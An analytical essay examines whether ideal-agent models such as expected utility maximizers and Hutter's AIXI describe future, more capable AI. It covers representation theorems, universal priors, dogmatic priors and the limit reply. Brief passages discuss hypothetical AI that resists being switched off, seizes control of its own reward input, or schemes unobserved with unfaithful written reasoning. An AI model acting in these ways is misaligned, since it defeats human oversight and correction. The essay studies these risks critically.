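# Are Theories of Ideal Agents Vindicated by Being About Future, More Capable AI?

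## What do ideal-agent models say, and why are they said not to fit today's AI?

An ideal agent is a mathematically defined agent that makes the best possible choices by some stated standard, usually with unlimited computation. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have devised such agents, and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed two of them. One is the expected utility maximizer, which picks the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability, have the highest total value to the agent. The other is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which starts with no knowledge of its world and still does as well as possible on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate.

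Neither model is a design for building an AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not directly give engineers the design of a modern combustion engine. Such models are attractive because they let people reason about an agent before anyone has built it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible, and which may therefore take apart human infrastructure and human bodies to get matter for more circuits. Hibbard needs no details of the machine's software to conclude this, only the premise that it does whatever best serves its goal. The conclusion depends on that premise, and critics doubt that trained neural networks satisfy it.

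### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveler who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To find out how much better, we can offer the traveler a lottery that ends in either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until it seems exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. That is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would lead to the same choices.

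The traveler now has to choose between a sure trip to Bangkok and a ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff, a 30% chance of Bangkok and a 10% chance of Amsterdam. The ticket's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.825, which is higher than Bangkok's 0.75, so an expected utility maximizer takes the ticket. If 15 percentage points of probability move from Cardiff to Amsterdam, the ticket's expected utility falls to 0.675 and the maximizer chooses the sure trip to Bangkok.

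In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified valuing a gamble by its average utility, starting from four axioms about preferences. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing leaves their order unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles just as the agent does.

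People often break these rules without feeling foolish. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Offered $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, many of the same people choose the larger prize. The two decisions differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each decision those 66 pay the same whichever option one takes. Independence therefore requires the same choice both times, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits the common pattern. A defender of the axioms can answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing, so the prizes were not the same. This saves the axioms, but the more finely one may redescribe outcomes,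 the less behavior the axioms rule out.

The lotteries come with known probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a companion theorem for the more common case in which the probabilities are not given. Preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms determine a utility function (up to a choice of scale) and a unique set of probabilities, so an observer could in principle infer from an agent's bets both what it believes and what it wants. In the debate over AI, a coherent agent is one whose choices fit a single consistent set of probabilities and preferences. The standard argument that agents should be coherent is that an incoherent agent can be money-pumped, meaning that it would accept each of a series of trades that together are certain to leave it worse off.

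These representation theorems establish that a utility function matching the agent's preferences exists, but it does not follow that the agent stores or consults that function, or multiplies anything by a probability.

### AIXI

Expected utility theory lets an agent start with almost any probabilities and any utilities, provided they are consistent. Hutter wanted a theory that did not leave these choices open, and had good reason to think that computing power alone would not settle them. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined exactly what the problem of driving a car is.

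The definition divides time into cycles, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a last cycle m. In each cycle the agent emits an action, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, for example, the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can, so reward plays the role that utility played for the traveler. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the difficulties with this model, illustrates the model with a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and the only thing he does not know is which game he is playing.

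If Alexei did know, the rest would be easy in principle, since he could work through every possible way of playing and keep the best. Because he doesn't, Hutter turned to the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Hutter treats every possible environment as a program for some fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program, and gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight. These starting weights, called the universal prior, are a numerical form of Occam's razor, although no program that fits the evidence is ruled out merely for being long. Applied to plain sequences of symbols, the same rule gives a sequence a probability of roughly 2 to the minus *K*, in the shorthand of *Open Problems in Universal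 Induction & Intelligence* (2009), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

The agent then learns simply by discarding every program whose output disagrees with what the agent has seen. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The same method handles random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

What remains is to plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent into one line. Write *x*ₜ for the observation *o*ₜ and the reward *r*ₜ of cycle *t* taken together, and 1:*m* for all the cycles from 1 to *m*, and the line becomes:

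$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big( \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* stands for a program representing one possible environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is the universal computer. The condition under the last sum selects the programs that print exactly the observations *o*₁ to *o*ₘ and the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₘ when *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. These include everything up to the present, so a program that got any past observation wrong contributes nothing. The large bracket holds the total reward from the current cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. To its left, each sum over an *x* averages over what the environment might send back in a given cycle, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then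 take the action that looks best. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent and the environment take turns, much as a chess player thinks through a move, the possible replies, and the best answer to each reply. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself instead of its score.

For example, suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still match its history, one 5 bits long with weight 1/32 and one 6 bits long with weight 1/64. Pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true environment, and pressing the right button earns 3 if the longer one is. Otherwise the reward is 0. Left scores 1 × 1/32, or 2/64, and right scores 3 × 1/64, or 3/64. AIXI therefore presses right, because the larger reward more than makes up for the longer program being less likely.

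With more cycles left, it might be worth pressing a button just to find out which world is the real one. In the formula, the value of exploring is exactly the later reward that the information is expected to add, so the agent stops exploring once it is sure enough of its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI gets the most reward of any agent on average, when environments are weighted by the universal prior, but not in every environment. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, and Hutter describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

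### Acting as if, and actually calculating

A definition of this sort specifies what the agent does for every possible history, but not how it works internally. The same is true of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent may behave as if it maximized expected utility, meaning that some utility function fits all its choices. Or it may choose by combining something like utilities and probabilities that it represents internally. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

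Philosophers have argued about which of these is described by decision theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which beliefs and utilities are psychologically real, with a behavioristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers mostly favor the mentalistic reading and economists the behavioristic. The choice affects even the axioms. If preferences are only patterns of choice, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that must choose will always choose something. If they are judgments, completeness is a substantial demand, because an agent may have no view on whether one option is better than another. Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, while the behavioristic one is indispensable for telling them how they ought to choose. Forecasting what an AI system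 will do is a descriptive use of the theory, so if Okasha is right, it requires the mentalistic reading and some evidence about the system's internal states.

AI safety researchers use the term "consequentialist cognition" for reasoning that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing how well those outcomes serve a goal. This is separate from the moral theory called consequentialism. The term comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Its entry *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a person who goes to the airport because she predicts that going there now will put her in Oxford tomorrow, though she has no fondness for airports. The entry also discusses the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips exist. To infer that this AI would try to make itself smarter, one has to assume that it can predict there will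 be more paperclips if it does so than if it doesn't, that it ranks outcomes by their paperclips, and that it takes the action it predicts will lead to more. Because real forecasts are uncertain, the ranking has to become a full utility function.

A system can show the outward pattern without the inner process. Two chess programs could always play the same moves even if one searches ahead, scores the positions it could reach and heads for the best, while the other looks up each position in an enormous table copied from the first program's moves. The same utility function fits both, but only the first engages in consequentialist cognition. If we redefine a draw as a win, the searching program immediately plays differently, while the table keeps returning the old moves. Hibbard's chess machine must be the first kind, because a table of chess moves would have no entry for dismantling the power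 grid.

### The objection and the reply

Critics of ideal-agent theory hold that trained neural networks look like collections of habits, not maximizers. Developers train a large language model to predict text and then adjust it with further training, some of it on tasks that earn a reward. Nobody writes a utility function into the network or lists the hypotheses it should weigh. The critics think this training produces many dispositions that depend on context. A model may be cautious under one phrasing of a request and bold under another, or reverse a stated preference after a rewording that should make no difference. If so, no single utility function over the options it chooses between fits its choices, and it fails even the undemanding as-if test. The model may still plan, sometimes at length, but planning is then another habit that only some contexts trigger. The critics object to describing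 these systems as ideal agents, and the objection does not require the systems to be weak. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent case in which AI moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Genewein and colleagues, who defend AIXI, concede much of this. They admit to a "significant gap" between the theory and current practice, and grant that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They consider it an open question whether models trained with rewards learn to make decisions in anything like AIXI's way. But they argue that AIXI is a procedure for learning, so it should be compared with a network's architecture together with its training algorithm, while a finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Even then, the more specialized network may outperform AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks,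 and AIXI's guaranteed advantage appears only as the range of tasks widens. These points narrow the dispute but don't remove the mismatch that critics point to. To address that mismatch, defenders rely on the limit reply, which holds that ideal-agent theory describes what AI systems approach as they grow more capable, not what they are now.

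## What exactly is claimed when the theory is said to be about future AI?

People mean different things when they say that ideal-agent theory is about future AI. Some mean that present systems belong to a different class, so findings about them don't carry over to future ones. Some mean only that an impossible ideal is a good starting point for research. Others mean the literal claim of the limit reply, that systems get closer to the ideal as they become more capable. Only this last claim would turn a theorem about ideal agents into a forecast about real ones.

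### Language models as the wrong subject

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that critics of the classic fears about AI have been studying the wrong systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) The fears began with the observation that humans steer the world toward their goals, and that cleverer humans do so better. Humans can also plot and deceive, and people whose values differ only slightly have often been bitter enemies, as the history of heresies shows. If humans are not the most capable planners possible, a more capable planner with slightly different values could out-plot us. The system in this argument models the world, privately works out which actions would achieve its goals, and then takes them.

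Critics answer that research on language models has found no such hidden planner, and that training would not produce one. Ruthenis agrees, but concludes that language models are therefore not on the way to general intelligence. On this view, they would remain safe even if they were made a thousand times larger, but for the same reason they would never invent a new field of science on their own. Engineers who remove this limit on ability will therefore also remove the protection, and they may not notice. A team convinced that language models are safe might change the architecture to get past some obstacle, still think of the result as a language model with a small tweak, and lose the property that made language models safe.

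This argument depends almost entirely on there being a single limit, which Ruthenis supports mainly with analogies (studying gorillas' brains won't teach anyone to win a moral argument with a human) and by putting the burden of proof on those who expect language models to scale to general intelligence. One commenter pointed out that a system might be able to plan without being able to plan secretly. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. If a single pass through the network, which produces one word or part of a word, is too weak for serious planning, the model has to plan in text that people can read. Such a system might automate research and still be unable to scheme unobserved. The commenter put the chance of this at around 15%, and another reader thought it much higher. A third replied that it would help only if the written reasoning faithfully reflected the real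 reasoning, and that developers were not on course to ensure this.

In the same discussion Ruthenis conceded that the essay's title might not be accurate, and restated its core claim as being that what current models compute need not include everything that goes on in a general intelligence. That is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to think that future systems will resemble ideal agents. Neither does the stronger version, because its model of a dangerous planner is a human being, and many humans violate the independence axiom when they answer Allais's lottery questions. Ruthenis still held to the forecast about language models in September 2025, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). However, a run of theorems proved by AI counts against it, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reopens predictions made that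 January because of them.

### Solving the unlimited case first

One can also use ideal agents without forecasting anything. In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends working out how a program would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer before considering real ones. Someone who couldn't solve the problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with a finite amount, and is probably confused about what the problem is.

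Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe rightly concluded that a person was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that appeared to play chess. He argued in part that no machine could play the game. Gears can do arithmetic, he reasoned, because each step follows from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from another. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game must end because the rules limit how long play can continue without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from the final positions, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find which of its current moves leads to the best result it can force.

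Shannon also showed that nobody could run this program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 ways for White to move and Black to reply, and about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways to play a game of 40 such pairs. A machine that checked a million of these variations per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed an approximation that searches a few moves ahead and scores the positions reached by counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as the number of moves available.

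In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its builders, describes a far stronger version of the approximate search. The machine examined 126 million positions per second on average. In three minutes it could follow every line about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it looked much further along lines where one side forces the other's replies. It judged positions by some 8,000 features, and the team spent most of the time between losing to Kasparov in 1996 and the rematch designing and tuning them. The perfect program needs none of these features, because it never has to guess how good an unfinished game is. But the approximate search depends on the idea of a tree of moves and replies, which came from the perfect program.

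Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, write in *MIRI's Approach* that they hope to do for AI in general what Shannon did for chess. They stress that Deep Blue never computed a full game tree and that Google DeepMind isn't trying to implement AIXI. One of their test problems is to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method doesn't work here because AIXI models each candidate world as a program and uses only the observations and rewards the program predicts. That is enough when the environment supplies a reward, but no sensor reports how much diamond there is in the universe. The diamond maker would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still recognize them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI's researchers did not know how to program this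 even with unlimited computation, and that gap in understanding is real whether or not any AI ever resembles AIXI. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger similarly explains that MIRI's researchers study decision theory to clear up confusions about what good reasoning is, not to ensure that future systems are "decision-theoretic".

Yudkowsky admits that the method has pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes that a test would expose go unnoticed. A theorist can also simplify away the part that was confusing. For example, one question is how an agent could trust a successor that it is about to build. Letting the agent simulate the successor exactly removes the difficulty, but only by making the agent larger than its successor, and the interesting case is an agent that builds something at least as capable as itself. Yudkowsky's warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write,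 and the remedy is to turn whatever was left out into a new requirement. A theorist can also keep the confusing part but hide it in a symbol. An agent that could drop an anvil on its own computer has to take that possibility into account, and one might write the value of a plan as its ordinary expected reward plus a term for any damage to the agent. This doesn't solve the problem unless someone can say how to compute that term.

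Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, accept that approximating AIXI may be a poor route to human-level AI. They still want to use agents like it not only to clarify concepts but to predict the hazards of broad classes of future systems, much as scientists worked out the principles of spaceflight before anyone had launched a spacecraft. For example, they cite Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 result that several kinds of reward-maximizing agent would seize control of their own input, like laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuits and neglected to eat. This result gives engineers a hazard to look out for. But the early theorists of spaceflight could count on gravity acting on every rocket, whereas no law of nature makes every AI a reward maximizer, so the result predicts what a particular future system will do only if that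 system is one of the kinds of agent Ring and Orseau analyzed.

### Will powerful agents be highly optimized?

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for studying unlimited agents does concern what future systems will be like. He says greater cognitive power "may sometimes" move an agent's behavior closer to the ideal and away from the quirks of its algorithm. Early chess programs made odd moves that revealed how they worked, while modern programs' moves just look good to a human. He is right to hedge, because people can't easily spot the remaining errors of a program that outplays every human.

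In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, which was online by 2015, Yudkowsky argued for the bolder thesis that any agent powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives will have been through strong and general optimization. Yudkowsky offers two arguments, either of which would be enough. First, the practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve a great deal of optimization. Second, an agent that became powerful without it could be expected to optimize itself afterwards.

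The thesis fails only if both arguments fail at once. Yudkowsky describes how that could happen. Developers would build a powerful intelligence by running known algorithms with huge amounts of computing power, and then somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. He thinks the second step would be harder.

The thesis is phrased as a probability, and a reader who discussed it online reported that Yudkowsky had put it at 75%. That figure is second-hand, since *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, as edited by Yudkowsky, Bagiński and others by November 2025, gives no number. It is also unclear exactly which claim the 75% applies to. Arbital readers asked whether "optimized" meant selected hard for one trait or improved along every dimension. Another critic was more than 95% sure of the thesis if it meant only that nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by accident.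 But the critic thought that known algorithms would then not be the exception they were supposed to be, because a known algorithm can itself be highly optimized. Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network is an example.

Today's neural networks seem to fit both the rule and the exception. Their developers apply large amounts of computing power to known training algorithms, as in the exception, but the training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve a score, as in the rule. If we count these networks under the rule, the thesis is true of systems that critics call bundles of habits, and we can no longer use it to answer those critics.

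A highly optimized system also need not be close to an ideal agent. Natural selection has optimized bacteria for billions of years without turning them into expected utility maximizers. Optimization pushes a system toward whatever scores well under the conditions in which it is optimized. To conclude that optimization will make future AI resemble AIXI or have a coherent utility function, a defender of the theory has to show that such agents score best under those conditions and that the process can find them.

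### A sound method without convergence

Suppose the AI system that matters most this century is a vast collection of learned skills. It reverses some of its preferences when someone rewords the question, and its influence comes from its speed and the thousands of copies at work. Convergence would then have failed, since the system grew powerful without becoming anything like an ideal agent. Unbounded analysis could still have been worthwhile, because its concepts might have gone into the system's design, as Shannon's tree went into Deep Blue's, or helped people see what the system lacked. But nobody could infer from AIXI what the system will want, or whether it will resist being switched off. The history of chess therefore supports the method but leaves convergence open, even for chess, since a program can beat the world champion and still be far from perfect play.

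Conversely, trial and error might produce future systems that behave almost exactly like ideal agents, while theorists' work on unlimited computation contributes nothing to building them or making them safe.

### The premises of the forecast

To get from ideal-agent theory to a justified forecast about powerful AI, one has to accept five premises:

1. There is an ideal for AI systems to approach, defined well enough that we can tell what counts as getting closer.
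2. Systems get closer to it as they become more capable.
3. The systems whose behavior will be decisive for the world come close to it.
4. The theory's conclusions are true of systems at that distance, and not only of the ideal itself.
5. Evidence that we can gather now bears on whether the other four premises are true.

The premise about decisive systems doesn't follow from the one about growing capability, because a system can move toward the ideal for decades and have its greatest effect on the world while still far from it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts an AI as sufficiently advanced if, among other things, it can be decisive in events on the largest scale. That criterion concerns the AI's effects, not how well it chooses. One commenter complained that the entry switches between the view that researchers can or should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view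 that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels of power, where AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

Some conclusions about ideal agents don't apply to agents that fall short of the ideal. Shannon imagines a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect, in which one resigns or both agree to a draw before making a move. This is a correct deduction about perfect players, but no real player, however strong, does this. Other conclusions may hold even for agents far from the ideal. According to Arbital, an AI would resist being switched off if it generally chose its actions for their consequences and knew both that it had an off-switch and that its goals would suffer if someone used it. An agent could meet those conditions and still make many mistakes.

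The forecast could be true without the premise about evidence, but no one would have good grounds for believing it, and critics could object that nothing would count against the limit reply. Ruthenis's argument is in tension with this premise. If language models are the wrong class of system, their incoherence is not evidence against the theory, but greater coherence as they improved would not be evidence for it either.

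## Is there one ideal agent for AI systems to approach?

Genewein and colleagues picture machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the far end, which increasingly powerful systems approach from below. But AIXI is a family of agents, because its formula contains a universal computer, *U*, that the theory doesn't specify. An environment's starting weight depends on the length of its program, and that length depends on the language the program is written in. A world with Newtonian gravity, for example, has a shorter program in a language that comes with a physics library than in one that doesn't. Each choice of *U* therefore gives its own universal prior and its own AIXI. The choice can matter enormously for an agent that acts, though it hardly matters for one that only makes predictions.

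### Why the choice is harmless for prediction

Any universal computer *U* can run programs written for another universal computer *V* by using an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates from *V*'s language. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program for any environment is at most 1,000 bits longer on *U* than on *V*, because one can always put the interpreter in front of the *V* program. More generally, the invariance theorem states that switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which is the same for all environments but not necessarily small.

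Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a limit on a predictor's error that depends on its starting weights. The predictor starts with a set of weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and before each new symbol in a sequence it gives a probability for every symbol that might come next. The squared differences between these probabilities and the true ones, summed over the whole sequence, have an expected total of at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. If the truth has a 100-bit program on *V*, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. On *U* the program might take 1,100 bits, which would raise the limit to about 762. The average error per symbol still approaches zero, because the expected total is finite and the sequence has no end.

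Theorists in this field therefore prove theorems that hold for every universal computer, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it does not depend on the choice of computer. It seems fair to hold AIXI to the same standard.

### An agent that never finds out

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its errors about other actions can last forever. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because she sees tomorrow's weather whatever she forecast.

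Suppose an agent has a habit that earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and two hypotheses about what would happen if it departed from the habit even once. Under the first, which has weight *w*, it would earn 0 at every step from then on. Under the second, which has weight 1 − *w*, it would earn 1 at every step from then on. Departing therefore has an expected reward of *w* × 0 + (1 − *w*) × 1 = 1 − *w* per step, compared with 0.5 for keeping the habit. If *w* exceeds 1/2, the agent keeps the habit.

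Suppose *w* is 0.6. Departing is worth 0.4, so the agent stays and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted that reward with certainty, so updating on it leaves their weights at 0.6 and 0.4. The agent therefore makes the same decision at every step and never learns what departing would bring. If departing would in fact have given a reward of 1, the agent loses half of the available reward forever, even though its reasoning contains no errors.

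An agent that starts with *w* = 0.4 leaves at once, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, and learns the truth in one step. If the truth is bad, it never earns anything again, and the cautious agent turns out to be luckier, though both act optimally by their own priors.

Much depends here on the word "forever". If the agent could return to its habit after a bad result, it would lose only a single reward of 0.5 from a failed trial. With *n* steps left, the trial would then be worth making when *n* is greater than *w*/(1 − *w*), which takes two steps at *w* = 0.6 and a hundred at *w* = 0.99. So a bad prior does lasting damage when mistakes are irreversible, or when the agent cares too little about the future to risk a small loss on a test. The designer has to choose how much AIXI cares about the future because, as Genewein and colleagues note, there is no uniquely best way to weigh near rewards against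 distant ones in tasks without a fixed end.

### An AIXI for every policy

An agent that considers every computable world, as AIXI does, need not do better than the agent in the toy example, which has only two hypotheses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this using policies, which are rules that fix an action for every possible history. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, the paper constructs a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy.

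*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) gives the simplest version of the recipe. It starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds a double of every environment. The double behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent keeps to a chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The doubles get 99% of the total weight and the originals get 1%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most 0.01, even if every original gives the maximum reward. Keeping to the policy is worth whatever it would earn under the ordinary prior, because the doubles and the originals agree on that path. The agent therefore stays as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. By staying, it gathers no evidence against the doubles, which keep their 99%. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the fear of "hell" (zero reward forever)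 holds the agent to an arbitrary policy.

The dogmatic prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight. For a system that only predicts, a change of this size would add at most ln 100, or about 4.6, to Hutter's limit on total error. The computer that corresponds to the dogmatic prior can run any program written for the original computer with only 7 extra bits. The two computers are therefore close by the measure that made the choice between them harmless for prediction, yet one may produce an agent that investigates its world and the other an agent that sits still.

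This can make AIXI worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. An AIXI that cared only about the very next reward would be unaffected, because the prior threatens only later rewards. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader imagined an AIXI that prints "I am stupid" repeatedly. Its owner could stop this by withholding all reward until the reward AIXI expected from obeying fell below the threshold for trying something else. But if that threshold were low enough, an occasional accidental reward might keep it printing.

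### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Perhaps AIXI is best in some sense that doesn't involve a prior, and the obvious candidate is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property whichever universal prior it uses, which seems to be the guarantee we want.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, not just AIXI, is Pareto optimal, provided that the environments include all the computable ones. Take the policy of always pressing the left button, and suppose that some rival does better in at least one environment. Then there is a first history after which the rival presses right. Now consider an environment that plays out this history whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment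 is peculiar, but a computer can simulate it, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse in it. Leike and Hutter call such environments the policy's buddies. Every policy has them, so no rival can do better in one environment without doing worse in another.

Leike concludes that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, and that it is a "relative" theory of intelligence. Hutter, who had once written that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", coauthored the paper that undermined the claim. AIXI is still the best agent as judged by its own prior, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it this way. The same paper describes a second universal agent, which predicts its future reward directly instead of modeling the environment. That agent also needs a prior, as does the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence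 that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments.

### Looking for a natural computer

The dogmatic prior comes from a computer chosen to produce it, so a natural reply is to use an ordinary computer instead. Readers in the online discussion thought that any ordinary programming language, such as C++, would do, though they admitted that this was instinct and not proof. They are probably right that a prior based on C++ would not give much weight to threats of eternal punishment, but attempts to define "ordinary" mathematically have not gone well.

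Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank universal computers by naturalness. He considered hopping at random from one computer to another, with a hop more likely the shorter the program by which one simulates the other. If the share of time spent at each computer settled down in the long run, those shares would give a ranking without anyone having to choose it. Müller showed that no such stable shares exist. Another idea is to accept only computers that a given reference computer can simulate with a short program, and perhaps also to require the reverse. But someone would still have to choose the reference computer, and the restriction might not exclude dogmatic priors. In the example above, simulation in one direction takes 7 bits. The program for the other direction has to describe little more than the original computer and the chosen policy, and the description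 of "do nothing" is very short.

Others have looked outside the mathematics for a way to choose the reference computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a computer amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and that it is easier to defend a code as natural than to defend a machine as natural. This makes the question better posed but doesn't answer it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes taking the physical universe as the reference computer, so that the complexity of a message becomes the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This reference would be the same for everyone in our universe. However, the same work reports that Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior, found an objective candidate and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a prior should be subjective because it represents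 what the reasoner already knows.

People who want to test real programs have to choose a reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) considers one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but uses a very simple one for its first tests, warning that the choice can change the results significantly for limited agents. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. AI developers already do something close to this. The resulting prior is sensible, but it depends on which sources the developers find interesting.

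### Making the agent explore

Leike analyzes two agents designed to fix the problem of an agent that never explores. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp enters a phase of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from it. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in any computable environment, meaning that the expected gap between the value of its behavior and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. BayesExp has a similar guarantee on average over time, if the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough. Neither guarantee depends on the choice of *U*.

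Suppose the agent with *w* = 0.6 uses Thompson sampling. At each draw it has a 40% chance of picking the hypothesis on which departing gives a reward of 1, and it then departs. The chance that it departs within ten draws is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. If the other hypothesis is true, it gets 0 from then on, but it counts as optimal because no action in its new situation would get more. The guarantee covers only how well the agent does from wherever it has ended up. An agent that meets it must eventually try everything that might lead to a high reward, including traps, and BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are probably disastrous.

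Readers in the online discussion made the same point. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could tell them apart will destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it surely depends on how probable the first theory is, and therefore on the prior. The right rate of exploration thus depends on what one believes. Another reader suggested a learning phase in which people override the agent's controls and force it to try things. But the agent's prior might favor a world just like ours except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results, and training could not safely test that.

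### Agreement after enough data

A weaker hope is that all sensible priors eventually lead to the same predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rely on the general form of this fact, which is that if a Bayesian reasoner's hypotheses include the true one, its predictions come to match those of the true hypothesis, even in a world that keeps changing.

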